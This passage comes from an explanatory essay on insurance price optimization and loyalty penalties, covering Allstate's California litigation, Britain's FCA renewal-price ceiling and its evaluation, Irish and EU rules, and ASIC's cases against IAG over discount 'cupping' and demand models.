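People also disagree about whether charging by risk is fair, since a young driver pays more for belonging to a group that has more accidents. *Premium Justice*, a law review article, defends risk-based pricing as fair and disputes that the central conflict is between fairness and efficiency. When insurers ask for exemptions from laws against age or sex discrimination, they similarly argue that it is fairer for each customer's price to reflect that customer's risk. Thomas warns that insurers undermine this argument when they also vary prices for reasons unrelated to risk.

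Public attitudes are less consistent. Thomas reports that people tend to object to penalties for loyalty but not to discounts for it. Vendors of optimization software for banks and insurers told him that most of their clients kept their investment quiet. Thomas also points to a legal duty peculiar to insurance. Customers must answer an insurer's questions truthfully so that it can assess their risk. If the insurer also uses the answers to estimate how large a price increase customers will accept, it may weaken public support for that duty.

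## The California case against Allstate

The plan Allstate filed in Maryland had a separate factor for each customer, so regulators could see it and ask what it was for. In California, critics accuse Allstate of using what it knew about customers' loyalty to set the size of two ordinary discounts. A filed rating plan would not reveal this, because it lists each discount without the reasons for its size. Allstate denies the accusation, and in 2024 it settled the resulting lawsuit for $25 million without admitting wrongdoing.

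### How a discount can contain a markup

California leaves insurers little room to add a factor like Complementary Group Rating. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, insurers must get the state's approval for their rates and file a class plan, California's name for a rating plan. They must use driving record, mileage and years of driving experience as rating factors. State law permits several other factors and prohibits the rest, including elasticity of demand, as Lowery (2022) explains in *Expert Testifies Allstate Overcharged Some Policyholders Total of Nearly $1B*.

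But an insurer must still choose a number for each permitted factor. Suppose a policy costs $1,000 before discounts, and claims data support a 20% discount for drivers with long, clean records. If the insurer knows that these drivers rarely leave, it might give them only 15% and charge them $850 instead of $800. The plan would still list a lawful factor for safe driving, and the drivers would still get a discount.

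Harvey Rosenfield, who wrote Proposition 103 and founded the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, accuses Allstate of using price optimization to charge loyal customers more. In The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 billion*, Rosenfield said the company had found "a pretty straightforward way of doing it without saying so".

### From federal court to the insurance commissioner

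In February 2015, California issued a notice ordering 750 insurers to refile their rates without price optimization, according to Darragh (2022), in *Allstate Price Optimization Hearing in California Scheduled for May*. Allstate did not submit a new plan in response, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Allstate Price Optimization*. The company either ignored the notice or, as it maintains, had no price optimization to remove.

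That August, Andrea Stevenson, an Allstate customer for more than 25 years, filed a class action in federal court, *Stevenson v. Allstate*. The complaint alleged that Allstate charged higher prices to customers who were unlikely to shop around than to others with the same risk, and never told them so. Allstate asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the insurance commissioner should consider the matter first. In March 2016 the court put the case on hold and referred it to the commissioner.

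On April 27, 2018, Commissioner Dave Jones ordered a hearing in proceeding NC-2018-00001. The hearing was to examine whether Allstate had used illegal price optimization, how it had built this into its rates or class plan, and how policyholders were affected. Consumer Watchdog joined the proceeding that year.

Lawyers then spent years gathering evidence. Allstate had to produce internal documents, its employees gave depositions, and the company filed its own *Respondents' Motion to Compel Discovery Against the California Department of Insurance*. The experts submitted written testimony in October 2021. In January 2022, Rosi, the department's chief administrative law judge, scheduled arguments over motions to strike testimony for April and the hearing for May 10 (Rosi, 2022). Around the same time, the parties agreed to try mediation.

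### What the experts concluded

Consumer Watchdog hired Allan Schwartz, a consulting actuary, who concluded that Allstate had considered elasticity of demand when setting its premiums from 2012 until at least October 2021. Schwartz found that two discounts, the Distinguished Driver Discount and the Multiple Policy Discount, were smaller than the cost analysis indicated. The Multiple Policy Discount was for customers who also bought other insurance from Allstate, such as a home policy. Consumer Watchdog says that the customers who received these discounts were among Allstate's safest and most profitable, and that Allstate knew they were unlikely to leave.

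Edward Cimini, a senior actuary at the California Department of Insurance, reviewed Allstate's internal documents, its filings and the depositions, and also concluded that the company had used price optimization. According to The Markup, he testified that drivers with more than 39 years of experience, who were unlikely to shop around, had received smaller discounts than they should have. A driver licensed at 16 would reach 39 years of experience at 55, the age above which customers in Israel's Georgia study were less likely to leave.

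Schwartz worked for an advocacy group that was a party to the case, so it matters that Cimini, the department's own actuary, agreed. Cimini was in effect testifying that the department had missed something when it approved the plan in 2011. But the two experts relied on much of the same evidence, and Allstate had not yet had the chance to cross-examine them at the hearing.

### The $1 billion estimate

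Schwartz estimated that Allstate had overcharged these customers by about $1.03 billion from 2012 to 2021. Schwartz calculated the overcharge on each affected policy from the gap between the indicated and selected relativities, or rating factors, and added up the overcharges over more than nine years. In the invented example, the 15% discount is a relativity of 0.85 and the 20% discount is 0.80, so each customer pays $50 too much.

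The loss depends on what would have happened to the base rate. Suppose half the insurer's customers get the discount and the other half pay the full $1,000. To give the correct 20% discount and still collect the same total premium, the insurer would have had to raise the base rate to about $1,028. Customers with the discount would then have paid about $822, so the smaller discount cost them $28, not $50. If the insurer could not have raised the base rate, they lost the full $50. An estimate that compares relativities but holds the base rate fixed could therefore overstate the loss considerably.

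Allstate told Darragh that Schwartz's analysis was faulty because it did not consider the weighting requirements in California law. That objection could rebut the accusation that the approved discounts were too small, if the law required smaller discounts. Allstate also said that customers had received every discount they qualified for under the approved plan, but this does not address whether those discounts were too small.

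### What a gap proves by itself

Proposition 103 ranks the mandatory factors by importance, with driving record first, mileage second and experience third. Optional factors, such as holding several policies, must carry less weight. Claims data do not always produce this order. If experience predicted claims better than mileage, an insurer would have to reduce the effect of experience on premiums, even for drivers whose claims records supported a larger discount. The selected relativities could then differ from the indicated ones because the insurer was obeying the law.

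The pattern of gaps can help test this explanation. An insurer that wants to give experience less weight can shrink the whole scale, reducing both the surcharges for new drivers and the discounts for experienced ones. If it cut only the discount for drivers with more than 39 years of experience, the weighting rules would be a less convincing explanation. The insurer's calculations would also help, because adjusting one part of the scale can also change the factor's overall weight.

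Moving relativities toward the average because the data are thin also reduces the largest discounts the most. If the customers who earned those discounts tend to be loyal, the result looks like a loyalty penalty even though nobody used a demand model. But a company of Allstate's size probably had plenty of data on experienced drivers and customers with several policies. The insurer could also be phasing in a larger discount, though this is harder to believe if the gap lasts nine years.

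A gap therefore proves that the selected price differs from the insurer's own cost estimate, but not that the insurer expected the customer to tolerate the difference. Suspicion that it did is stronger if the gaps are consistently largest for loyal customers, but loyalty may correlate with something else that affected the choice of price, such as a clean driving record.

How much this matters depends on which rule the state applies. California defines price optimization as "any method of taking into account" one customer's or group's willingness to pay more than others, so proving it requires evidence of what the insurer considered. But Schwartz and Cimini also argued that Allstate's selections were not actuarially sound estimates of cost. A regulator could decide whether they were sound without knowing Allstate's motive, although it would still have to address the weighting rules.

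Allstate also pointed out that the department had reviewed and approved its 2011 plan without raising these concerns. That approval is weak evidence of Allstate's reasons for the discounts.

### What internal documents add

Consumer Watchdog says documents obtained from Allstate show that the company considered price elasticity when it chose the discounts, knowing that experienced drivers were unlikely to leave. Almost any insurer that forecasts renewals will know that these drivers tend to stay, so the accusation depends on whether Allstate used that knowledge to choose the discounts.

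If an analyst compared the expected profit from a 15% discount and a 20% discount, then recommended 15% because few customers would leave, that would be direct evidence of purpose. A presentation that only listed renewal rates by years of experience would not be, unless someone used it in the meeting where the company chose the discounts. Documents showing that staff reduced a discount because the weighting rules required it could help Allstate.

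The public cannot tell which kind of document the experts saw. According to Lowery, the public version of Cimini's testimony omits the reasons for concluding that Allstate used price optimization. Readers can see what two actuaries concluded from the evidence, but not enough of the evidence to judge whether those conclusions follow.

An Allstate spokesman told The Markup that the company had never used price optimization to set premiums in California because it "does not take into account an individual's or class's willingness to pay" more than others. This wording closely follows the state's definition of price optimization, so the dispute is mainly about what Allstate did rather than what the term means. If Consumer Watchdog has described the documents accurately, they contradict the denial.

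### A settlement without a public finding

In May 2024 the federal court approved the $25 million settlement, which covered more than 1.2 million California policyholders, according to *Federal Court Approves $25 Million Class Action Settlement* (2024), an announcement by Tycko & Zavareei, a law firm that represented the customers. That averages about $21 each, before any legal costs. Schwartz's $1.03 billion, divided among the same number of people, would be roughly $860 each.

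The settlement was about 2.4% of Schwartz's estimate, but the true overcharge may have been larger. Stevenson's side had to weigh the risk of losing after nine years of litigation, and Allstate had to weigh the risk of a much larger judgment. Neither the payment nor the approval establishes whether Allstate used price optimization.

The commissioner has issued no known decision on the three questions. The last confirmed step in the agency's proceeding is the January 2022 schedule, and it is unclear whether the May hearing took place. The California Department of Insurance's *Orders of the Commissioner re Rating and Underwriting Practices*, which covers 2023 to 2026, lists two settlements with Allstate companies under other file numbers but nothing for NC-2018-00001.

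Allstate also avoided the fines that Consumer Watchdog had suggested were possible. The group counted about 4.3 million violations and calculated a minimum penalty of $10.86 billion. That is about $2,500 per violation, although the group gave the penalty as $5,000 per violation, or $10,000 for willful ones.

As part of the settlement, Allstate filed a new class plan that, according to Tycko & Zavareei, does not consider willingness to pay. The company also agreed not to use price optimization for personal car insurance in California. But this promise is hard to check from the new plan, for the same reason that the alleged practice was hard to detect in the old one.

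### The cases involving Farmers and Texas

Farmers Insurance Exchange and a related company, Mid-Century, faced the same accusation in a California proceeding with a 2017 file number. Consumer Watchdog took part in that case too, and its actuary testified that Farmers had used price optimization (Schwartz, 2019, *Pre-Filed Direct Testimony of Allan I. Schwartz*). The public version of the testimony is redacted, and no outcome of the proceeding has been found.

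In Texas, customers sued Allstate in federal court on April 28, 2020, two months after The Markup and Consumer Reports published their analysis of the Maryland plan. They alleged that long-standing customers generally paid more than otherwise identical customers who had joined more recently. Allstate sold car insurance through several companies, some of which no longer accepted new customers. According to The Markup's *Texas Drivers Sue Allstate over Secret "Suckers List"*, the plaintiffs also alleged that existing customers in these closed companies generally paid much more than new customers elsewhere in the group for much the same coverage.

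This resembles the two-company arrangement that the NAIC's recommendations did not clearly prohibit. However, customers with the same coverage can have very different risks, so a price gap between an old company and a new one does not by itself show that the insurer penalizes loyalty. The comparison with otherwise identical customers would be stronger evidence, if the plaintiffs could prove it.

The Texas plaintiffs had one advantage over Stevenson, because Allstate had acknowledged using a retention model in their state. In 2015 Deeia Beck, head of the state office that represents insurance consumers, wrote to Allstate that its proposed model would violate several Texas laws. Beck also objected to different caps on increases for different groups, such as 25% for older drivers and 40% for young ones. In July 2016 Allstate told Ohio's regulator that it was still using the model in Texas but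 had it under "active review".

The plaintiffs would still have to show how the model affected their premiums. Allstate said that the complaint had no merit and that the company rewarded long-term customers for their loyalty. The suit was still in progress in February 2022, the latest date for which public reports confirm its status.

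## Britain's ban on higher renewal prices, and Ireland's version

Since January 1, 2022, British insurers may not charge a customer renewing a home or motor policy more than they would charge the same person as a new customer. The rule applies whatever the insurer's reasons, so it mostly avoids the question the experts had to argue about in California, which was why Allstate chose its discounts.

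The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British insurers treat their customers, wrote the rule after a two-year study of the market. In 2025 its economists evaluated the results using records of millions of policies. They found much less price walking, but the evidence that customers as a whole were paying less was weaker.

### How British insurers priced renewals

The study's final report, the FCA's *General insurance pricing practices* (2020), drew on policy records from 2014 to 2018, insurers' pricing models and surveys of more than 10,000 customers. Most insurers in the sample estimated the cost of a policy with one set of models and chose the margin with another. Some of the margin models estimated demand for new policies and renewals, and others predicted which customers would buy add-ons, such as legal cover, or take out premium finance, a loan for paying in installments.

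Most insurers also estimated each customer's value over several years, which led them to charge less in the first year and more at renewal. New customers' prices were sometimes below cost, and many insurers kept raising the margin even after they had recovered the initial discount.

The FCA compared what new and long-standing customers paid for a typical risk:

| Policy | New customer | With the insurer for more than five years | Difference |
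|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | £285 | £370 | 30% |
| Buildings | £130 | £238 | 83% |
| Buildings and contents | £165 | £287 | 74% |
| Contents only | £56 | £138 | 146% |

Six million policyholders paid high prices in 2018. If they had paid the average for their risk, they would have saved £1.2 billion, or about £200 each. The threshold for a high margin was a premium 50% above the competitive level, according to *GI pricing practices market study* by the economics consultancy Oxera. The £1.2 billion therefore leaves out customers who paid a smaller loyalty penalty. It also isn't a forecast of what a ban would save, because a ban would change the average price too.

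Despite these margins, the FCA found no evidence that insurers' overall profits were excessive. Insurers used part of the money from loyal customers to fund other customers' first-year discounts, and they spent about £2 billion a year attracting business.

The study also gives a partial answer to the American dispute about who pays. Motor customers under 45 had been with their insurer for less than two years on average, compared with more than four years for those aged 65 and over. Among people with combined buildings and contents policies, those with incomes below £30,000 paid higher margins than those with higher incomes. The study found some evidence that vulnerable customers paid more relative to their risk in home insurance, but none in motor insurance. People who paid high premiums were less likely to know that renewing affected their price.

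Since 2017, insurers had been required to show the previous year's price on renewal notices, but price walking continued. Many policies renew automatically unless the customer objects, and some insurers made it hard to leave by requiring a phone call to stop the renewal instead of letting customers do it online. Consumer groups and insurers both opposed a ban on automatic renewal, because people who forgot to renew could end up uninsured. The regulator instead required insurers to let customers cancel automatic renewal through every channel they could use to buy the policy.

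### The 2022 pricing rule

The rule is in a chapter of the regulator's handbook, the FCA's *ICOBS 6B Home insurance and motor insurance pricing*. For each renewal, the insurer must work out the "equivalent new business price", which is what it would charge this customer as a new one. The renewal price may not be higher:

renewal price ≤ equivalent new business price.

The insurer calculates this ceiling when it prepares the renewal notice. It must account for anything it has learned about the customer's risk during the policy, such as data from a device that records their driving. It must also subtract any cash incentive a new customer would get, such as a free month or a shopping voucher.

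The insurer must assume that the customer is using the same sales channel as when they first bought the policy. Each price comparison website counts as a separate channel. Suppose a woman bought her policy by phone in 2019. If a new customer with her details would now pay £460 by phone and £400 through a comparison website, the insurer can charge her up to £460 to renew.

The rule limits the price an insurer can charge but doesn't prescribe how to calculate it. The insurer can still maximize profit and use a demand model to set prices for new customers. In *General Insurance Pricing Practices Q&As on the published rules*, the FCA confirms that the pricing rules are not intended to restrict how insurers set margins on new business.

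If two new customers each cost £400 to insure, an insurer might quote £430 to the one it expects to compare prices and £500 to the other. A year later, if nothing else has changed, it can renew both policies at those prices. The second customer pays £70 more each year without ever paying more than an equivalent new customer. Separate rules require insurance products to offer fair value, which limits how much more the insurer can charge the second customer, but they don't require equal margins.

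The FCA also lets insurers set a renewal price below the ceiling "based on any factor, including the customer's tenure". Prices within the limit can therefore still depend on how likely each customer is to leave, as with the constrained optimizer described earlier. Insurers can also wait for customers to call and negotiate. Under the rule, a loyal customer can't be charged more than a new one, but can still be charged more than another renewing customer who is more likely to leave.

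A second rule bars insurers from systematically discriminating by tenure when they calculate the ceiling, and since September 2024 the FCA has made clear that this covers unintentional discrimination. An insurer can break the rule by using a factor that correlates closely with tenure, or several factors that together lead to higher margins for long-standing customers. The insurer therefore has to check the resulting prices, not just delete tenure from the list of inputs.

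### Why the regulator did not ban optimization

The FCA considered stopping insurers from assessing how likely a customer was to renew or negotiate, and its *General Insurance Pricing Practices Market Study Final Report Annex 1* (2020) summarizes the responses. Consumer bodies and some others argued that pricing based on these assessments was inherently unfair and could discriminate against vulnerable people. Insurers generally thought a ban would limit competition and innovation, and some said the models used for the assessments helped them offer complex or niche products.

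The FCA decided against banning price optimization because it thought the practice could help competition. As in Thomas's model, insurers compete harder when they can aim discounts at a rival's customers. The regulator wanted to keep those discounts while stopping insurers from charging more to people who don't know how the market works and so don't compare offers.

It also rejected a cap on the margin from each customer. Insurers could have kept raising prices up to the cap, and some customers might have been left without insurance. Resetting the price after a set number of renewals would have allowed price walking in the years before each reset.

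The chosen rule relies on competition for new customers. An insurer that wants to charge its loyal customers more must also raise its prices for equivalent new customers, and then it loses business. This works well if those new customers compare prices, but less well for groups who seldom do so even when they first buy, since the insurer can charge both new and existing members of the group more.

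The FCA found that factors other than price walking, such as competition between brands and customers' characteristics, accounted for much of the variation in margins on new customers. It took this as a sign that price-sensitive customers would still get good offers. But the finding also means that the rule did not address a large part of the variation in margins.

### Prices before and after

Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, collected data from 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers, which had about 80% and 57% of their markets. Each company supplied records for roughly a tenth of its customers from the start of 2019 to March 2024. The average prices, not adjusted for inflation or risk, were:

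| | Home, 2019–21 | Home, 2022–24 | Motor, 2019–21 | Motor, 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New customers | £176.64 | £222.36 | £458.24 | £569.38 |
| Existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 | £437.48 | £460.19 |
| Who paid more | Existing, by £95.38 | Existing, by £49.17 | New, by £20.76 | New, by £109.19 |

In home insurance, the gap between new and existing customers' prices nearly halved, almost entirely because new customers paid about £46 more. Existing customers paid 49 pence less. The rule may still have helped them, because inflation was high and insurers' expected claims costs rose sharply, so their premiums might otherwise have gone up.

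The market study found that long-standing motor customers paid 30% more than others with the same typical risk. Average prices hid this difference because, before the rule, existing customers as a whole paid slightly less than new ones.

Both results are possible because long-standing motor customers are, on average, safer to insure. They tend to have more driving experience, and the insurer knows more about them. Suppose a new customer has expected claims of £380 and an existing one has expected claims of £280. If both pay £440, the insurer expects to have £60 left after claims from the new customer and £160 from the existing one. Although the prices are equal, the existing customer is overcharged by £100, because a price of £340 would leave the insurer the same £60.

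The regulator therefore expected the motor gap to widen, and counted the change from £20.76 to £109.19 as a success. But the gap could also widen if new customers became riskier or if rising repair costs affected new customers more. Margins are better evidence because they take expected claims into account, and after 2022 they rose much less steeply with tenure in both home and motor insurance.

Even the margins are imperfect. Chan and colleagues defined the margin as the price minus expected claims, divided by the price. Several insurers changed how they estimated expected claims during the period, which makes comparisons over time less reliable. The margin also leaves out the cost of serving each customer. Older customers who prefer the phone may cost more to serve, which could explain some of their higher margin. The evaluation rejected an alternative measure, expected claims divided by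 price, partly because it omits these costs, but the margin is one minus that ratio and omits them too.

### Did the rule lower average prices?

The price comparisons do not show what would have happened without the rule. Every insurer had to comply from the same day, so there was no unaffected group to compare with. The evaluation instead compared policies that had a lot of price walking before the rule with policies that had little.

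The FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies Technical Annex* (2025) sorts policies into about 15,000 groupings by underwriter, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover. Within each grouping, it uses 2021 data to estimate how much the margin rose with each extra year of tenure, after controlling for the customer's year of birth, postcode area and other details. This estimate, w, is zero for a grouping with no price walking.

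They then fitted a regression to the price of each policy:

price = grouping effect + month effect + β × w × after + error.

"After" is 1 for policies that began in 2022 or later and 0 for earlier ones. The grouping effect accounts for lasting differences between types of policy, and the month effect accounts for changes common to all of them, such as general inflation. If β is negative, prices in groupings with more price walking fell relative to prices in groupings with less.

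For motor insurance, β was −247.02. The economists multiplied this by the fall in the average w to get an average saving of £6.63 per policy (95% confidence interval £0.68 to £12.59). These figures imply that w fell by about 0.027, so the margin rose by 2.7 percentage points less with each extra year of tenure. Across 27.9 million policies, the saving is £184.9 million a year, or about £1.6 billion over ten years when discounted at 3.5% a year (95% confidence interval £163 million to £3.0 billion).

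The regulator had forecast savings of £4.2 billion over ten years. Its first published figure was £3.7 billion, which it revised after correcting a coding error, according to the FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study*. Motor insurance accounted for £2.5 billion of the forecast, so the central estimate is a little under two-thirds of the motor forecast. Home insurance was supposed to provide the other £1.7 billion, but the evaluation found no statistically significant effect on average home insurance prices. The rule may have had little effect on home insurance, perhaps because fewer companies dominate that market, or the evaluation's method may have missed the effect.

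The motor saving is itself uncertain. The FCA reports the full-sample regression in several versions:

| Version | Estimate of β for motor | Standard error | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version, with the most extreme prices removed | −247.02 | 113.20 | Yes |
| Fewer extreme prices removed | −210.19 | 163.14 | No |
| No prices removed | −167.49 | 196.78 | No |
| With controls for tenure, age, place and vehicle | −156.98 | 158.79 | No |
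| Simpler measure of price walking | −233.14 | 124.30 | No |

All five estimates are negative, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the standard errors are probably too small because the calculation treats w as known rather than estimated. The economists acknowledged this but found the usual correction impractical with so much data. If the main version's standard error were only about 11% larger, its result would no longer be significant either.

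The method also assumes that the rule did not affect groupings without price walking. The FCA says it cannot be fully confident of this, because an insurer that lost money on one type of policy may have raised prices on another. If the price falls by £5 in a grouping with price walking and rises by £5 in an equally large grouping without it, customers save nothing on average, but the regression measures a relative fall of £10 and counts it as a saving.

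Some problems could have hidden part of the effect instead. Many insurers said they had changed their pricing before January 2022, so the "before" period already included some of the rule's effects. Insurers also sold 42% of policies through comparison websites in groupings with above-median price walking, compared with 5% in the others. Prices in the two sets of groupings had followed similar trends before 2022, but repair costs, inflation or the end of pandemic lockdowns could have affected the two sets differently afterward.

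The separate results for new and existing motor customers are also puzzling. The estimate for new customers was −614.06, so their prices fell relative to those in groupings with less price walking, although one would expect them to rise most where insurers had relied most on cheap first years. The estimate for existing customers was −319.90, and the combined estimate of −247.02 does not lie between the two. A change in the mix of new and existing customers can cause this, but the discrepancy makes it harder to accept the £6.63 as a simple transfer from new customers to loyal ones. Chan and colleagues left such breakdowns out of their main report because they found them hard to interpret.

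They also could not tell whether the people who gained were vulnerable customers who found it hard to shop around or wealthy ones who did not bother. Some of those who lost their discounts may have been poor people who shopped around carefully. Motor insurers also raised the compulsory excess, the part of each claim that customers must pay themselves, so some customers may have received less cover for their money.

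The share of customers leaving their insurer each year changed little between 2020 and 2022, although critics had warned that people would stop shopping around. It went from 26% to 25% in home insurance and from 39% to 40% in motor insurance. Newer customers left slightly more often than before, and long-standing ones less often.

Compliance cost small insurers more than the regulator had forecast. Their one-off costs averaged £5.0 million, compared with a forecast of £2.2 million, while large insurers reported an average of £6.3 million, compared with a forecast of £9.4 million. Annual costs were higher than forecast for both groups, at £0.8 million rather than £0.3 million for small insurers and £1.2 million rather than £0.7 million for large ones. Only 11 companies supplied usable figures, and those with high costs may have been more eager to report them.

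### Ways around the rule

An insurance group can obey the ceiling at every renewal and still charge inert customers more by using several brands. Chan and colleagues call one such strategy brand cycling. Suppose a group sells policies under brand A for £300 until it has many customers. It then launches brand B at £300 and raises brand A's price to £400, which obeys the ceiling because new customers of A also pay £400. People who compare prices move to B or to another company, and inert customers stay with A and pay the higher price.

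An insurance group can do something similar with tiers by renaming its existing policy "Gold", keeping the price, and attracting new customers with a cheaper "Bronze" version. According to data from the comparison website Go.Compare, the number of basic "essentials" motor policies had almost tripled since the rule began. Insurers may have been avoiding the rule, but household costs were also rising quickly, and many people may have wanted cheaper cover.

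The FCA anticipated some of these tactics. If an insurer stops actively selling a policy, it must base the ceiling on the closest similar product it still sells or, if it has none, the closest one its group still sells. Insurers should not move existing customers to another company in the group, or to a superficially different product, if the main effect is to raise what they pay. These provisions cover part of what the NAIC's recommendations left open for US insurance groups. They are harder to apply to brand cycling, where the insurer keeps brand A on sale and doesn't move its customers. The FCA judges such cases individually.

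Insurers could also have charged renewing customers more through add-ons and premium finance, because they earned most of their profits from these and other activities outside the basic business of covering risks. In the market study, 51% of motor customers and 25% of home customers used premium finance. The rule therefore applies the same ceiling to add-on prices and premium finance interest rates. An insurer can still charge a high interest rate if new customers pay it too, subject to the fair-value rules. The FCA had not seen evidence that insurers progressively raised add-on margins or interest rates at renewal, so this part of the rule was mainly a precaution.

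Insurers can also offer incentives with no definite cash value, such as a toy or a chance to win back the premium. These do not count toward the ceiling, but discounts and vouchers do. If a "prize draw" guarantees every new customer some refund, the FCA expects the insurer to show that it is not discriminating by tenure.

### What supervisors found

Insurers had to send the regulator pricing data by tenure, and a senior manager had to attest each year that the company complied. Supervisors investigated companies that could not attest or whose data looked suspicious, and followed up complaints about rising premiums. According to Chan and colleagues, most breaches came from technical errors, such as a system failing to use a customer's updated details. A few companies had misunderstood the rules. Supervisors found no evidence of deliberate evasion in these cases, and the companies compensated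 affected customers. The evaluation gives no total for the breaches or the compensation.

In some groupings, margins still rose with tenure after 2022. Supervisors accepted many of the insurers' explanations, including that customers who care less about price tend to stay longer. Suppose an insurer starts with 100 customers who compare prices and 100 who don't, and earns a 10% margin on the first group and 25% on the second. Half the first group and 90% of the second renew each year. The average margin is 17.5% at the start. After five renewals, about 3 of the first group and 59 of the second remain, and the average margin is about 24%, even though the insurer never raised its margin on any customer.

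Chan and colleagues write that this kind of difference does not breach the rules. Under the FCA's stricter guidance, higher margins for long-standing customers are a sign of possible discrimination, even if the insurer ignores tenure within each group. The insurer must then give a legitimate reason for the difference. The higher cost of a sales channel would be a legitimate reason for the 25% margin. But if the insurer used a demand model to set the margin based on these customers being unlikely to compare prices, accepting that explanation would let much of the old loyalty penalty return through new customers' quotes.

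### Ireland and the European Union

Ireland's central bank banned price walking in home and motor insurance from July 1, 2022, six months after Britain, but let insurers keep first-year discounts. From the second renewal onward, an insurer may not charge a customer more than it would charge an equivalent customer renewing for the first time. The British rule uses a new customer's price as the benchmark instead.

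Suppose an Irish insurer charges a new customer €400, then €520 at the first renewal. If the customer's risk and the insurer's general prices do not change, the insurer can keep charging €520 but cannot raise the price to €560 and then €600 at later renewals. The Irish rule would therefore allow the jump from $756 to $1,050 in the earlier invented example of a cheap first year. In Britain, an insurer could not charge more than the new customer's price even at the first renewal.

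This design lets insurers keep the offers that attract people who switch every year, and inert customers continue to pay for those offers. Competition also restrains the benchmark less, because many first-time renewers have stopped comparing policies, while new customers have often just done so. An insurer will therefore lose fewer customers by raising the first renewal price than by raising the new-customer price, and the higher renewal price then becomes the limit for everyone who has stayed longer. However, the Irish rule gives insurers less reason to raise prices for new customers, who paid most of the cost of narrowing the gap in British home insurance. The British evaluation cannot show which design leaves customers better off, because it covers only Britain.

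The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, the European Union's insurance supervisor, addressed the same practice in a 2023 supervisory statement on differential pricing. It said that repeatedly raising renewal prices for customers who are unlikely to shop around can lead to unfair treatment, and it explained how it expects national regulators to apply existing rules on designing and selling insurance. The statement does not set a ceiling on renewal prices, as the British and Irish rules do, and it does not ban all price differences unrelated to risk.

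## Loyalty discounts and pricing algorithms at Australia's largest insurer

Insurance Australia Group (IAG), Australia's largest general insurer, promised discounts to customers who stayed for many years or held several policies. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial services, has twice sued IAG subsidiaries over whether customers got the full value of those discounts. Both cases concern whether the prices customers paid matched what the insurer had told them, unlike the British rule, which compares the prices of renewing and new customers.

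In 2023 the Federal Court decided a case about "cupping", a rule that limited how far a premium could fall at renewal. A second case, about a demand model, went to trial in April 2026.

### How cupping reduced a discount

Insurance Australia Limited, an IAG subsidiary, sold car, home, boat and caravan policies under the NRMA Insurance brand. From March 2014 to September 2019, its pricing algorithm limited how much premiums could rise or fall at renewal. The cap on increases lowered some customers' premiums, and the limit on decreases, called the cup, raised others'.

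The court's judgment in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Insurance Australia Limited* (Abraham, 2023) describes how the algorithm set premiums. The algorithm calculated a base premium, subtracted the customer's loyalty discount and no-claim bonus, and compared the result with the previous year's premium. If the premium had fallen by more than a set percentage, the algorithm raised the base premium until the discounted premium was within the limit.

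Suppose a customer paid A$1,000 last year and now qualifies for discounts of 25%, and the cup lets premiums fall by at most 10%. In this invented example, the calculation looks like this:

| | Without the cup | With the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Base premium | A$1,100 | A$1,200 |
| Discounts of 25% | A$275 | A$300 |
| Renewal premium | A$825 | A$900 |

The cup sets a minimum premium of A$900, so the algorithm raises the base premium to A$1,200, and the 25% discount brings it down to A$900. The renewal documents show only the figures in the right-hand column. The arithmetic in them is correct, and the discount looks A$25 larger than it would without the cup, but the customer pays A$75 more.

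The effect could last for years. Later premiums depended partly on the previous year's base premium, so some stayed too high even if the cup did not apply again.

In total, cupping raised premiums about 1,785,000 times, on about 705,000 policies. Customers missed out on A$60.2 million in discounts before taxes, an average of about A$34 each time. That was about 5% of the premiums they paid.

The cup applied to any customer whose premium fell far enough, without any prediction of who would leave. But a large loyalty discount made such a fall more likely, so customers promised the largest discounts were also the most likely to be affected.

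### Why the insurer kept the cup

The insurer introduced the cup during Go Discounts, a project to make its discounts simpler and more transparent. Without the cup, the project would have given some customers much larger discounts. Abraham found that the insurer had intentionally designed and approved the cup, and that one consideration was the profit it might otherwise lose.

The insurer argued that the cap and the cup worked together to protect customers from sudden price changes. ASIC replied that the cap could not help a customer in a year when the cup raised their premium, and that both rules protected the insurer's revenue. According to ASIC, the insurer had expected to lose customers if premiums changed by more than A$100 in either direction. Even a price cut can cause customers to leave, through the "let sleeping dogs lie" effect described earlier.

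Some staff knew the cup would reduce discounts, and some raised concerns. Some also recognized customers would not notice, because the figures in the renewal documents would add up. The insurer had several chances to remove the cup between 2014 and 2016. None of the committees that first approved it directly considered whether customers could see its effect, and nobody told the board about it.

In May 2019, an outside firm that had found a problem with cupping at another insurer alerted the company. The company reported the matter to ASIC in September and removed the cup, but kept the cap.

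Soon after ASIC sued, the insurer admitted breaking the law. Justice Abraham accepted that it had not intended to mislead anyone, as both sides agreed, and imposed the A$40 million penalty they had proposed. According to ASIC's *IAL penalised $40 million over pricing discount failures* (2023), this was the largest penalty ever imposed on an insurer for breaking these consumer protection laws.

The penalty covered only the period from October 2015, because of time limits on bringing such claims. Customers missed out on A$35.4 million in discounts in that period, slightly less than the penalty. The insurer also had to refund customers, including those affected before October 2015. By March 2023 it had issued payments to all of them, with limited exceptions.

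Nobody in the case argued that the premiums were excessive. The insurer said it could have charged the same amounts if it had properly explained how it calculated them. A US regulator applying the rule against unfair discrimination would also ask whether customers with the same expected costs paid different premiums, and explaining the calculation in the renewal documents would not answer that question.

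### A discount on a premium that has already gone up

In August 2023, ASIC sued Insurance Australia Limited again, along with another IAG subsidiary, Insurance Manufacturers of Australia. This case concerns home insurance sold under three other brands, SGIO, SGIC and RACV. According to ASIC (2023), the two companies renewed more than a million home policies between January 2017 and December 2022. The trial on liability ended on May 1, 2026, and Justice Anderson reserved judgment. As of early December 2026, no decision is known.

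SGIO and SGIC customers could get a "Loyalty Discount" based on how long they had held policies with the brand and how many they held. RACV customers could get one discount for years of membership and another for holding several policies. ASIC's *Second Further Amended Concise Statement* (2025) describes how the insurers allegedly calculated renewal premiums:

1. A demand model predicted how likely each customer was to renew at different prices.
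2. A process called renewal optimization used these predictions to help set an initial premium. It aimed to cover claims, reach a desired level of profit and meet other goals.
3. The insurer subtracted any discounts from the initial premium and added government charges.

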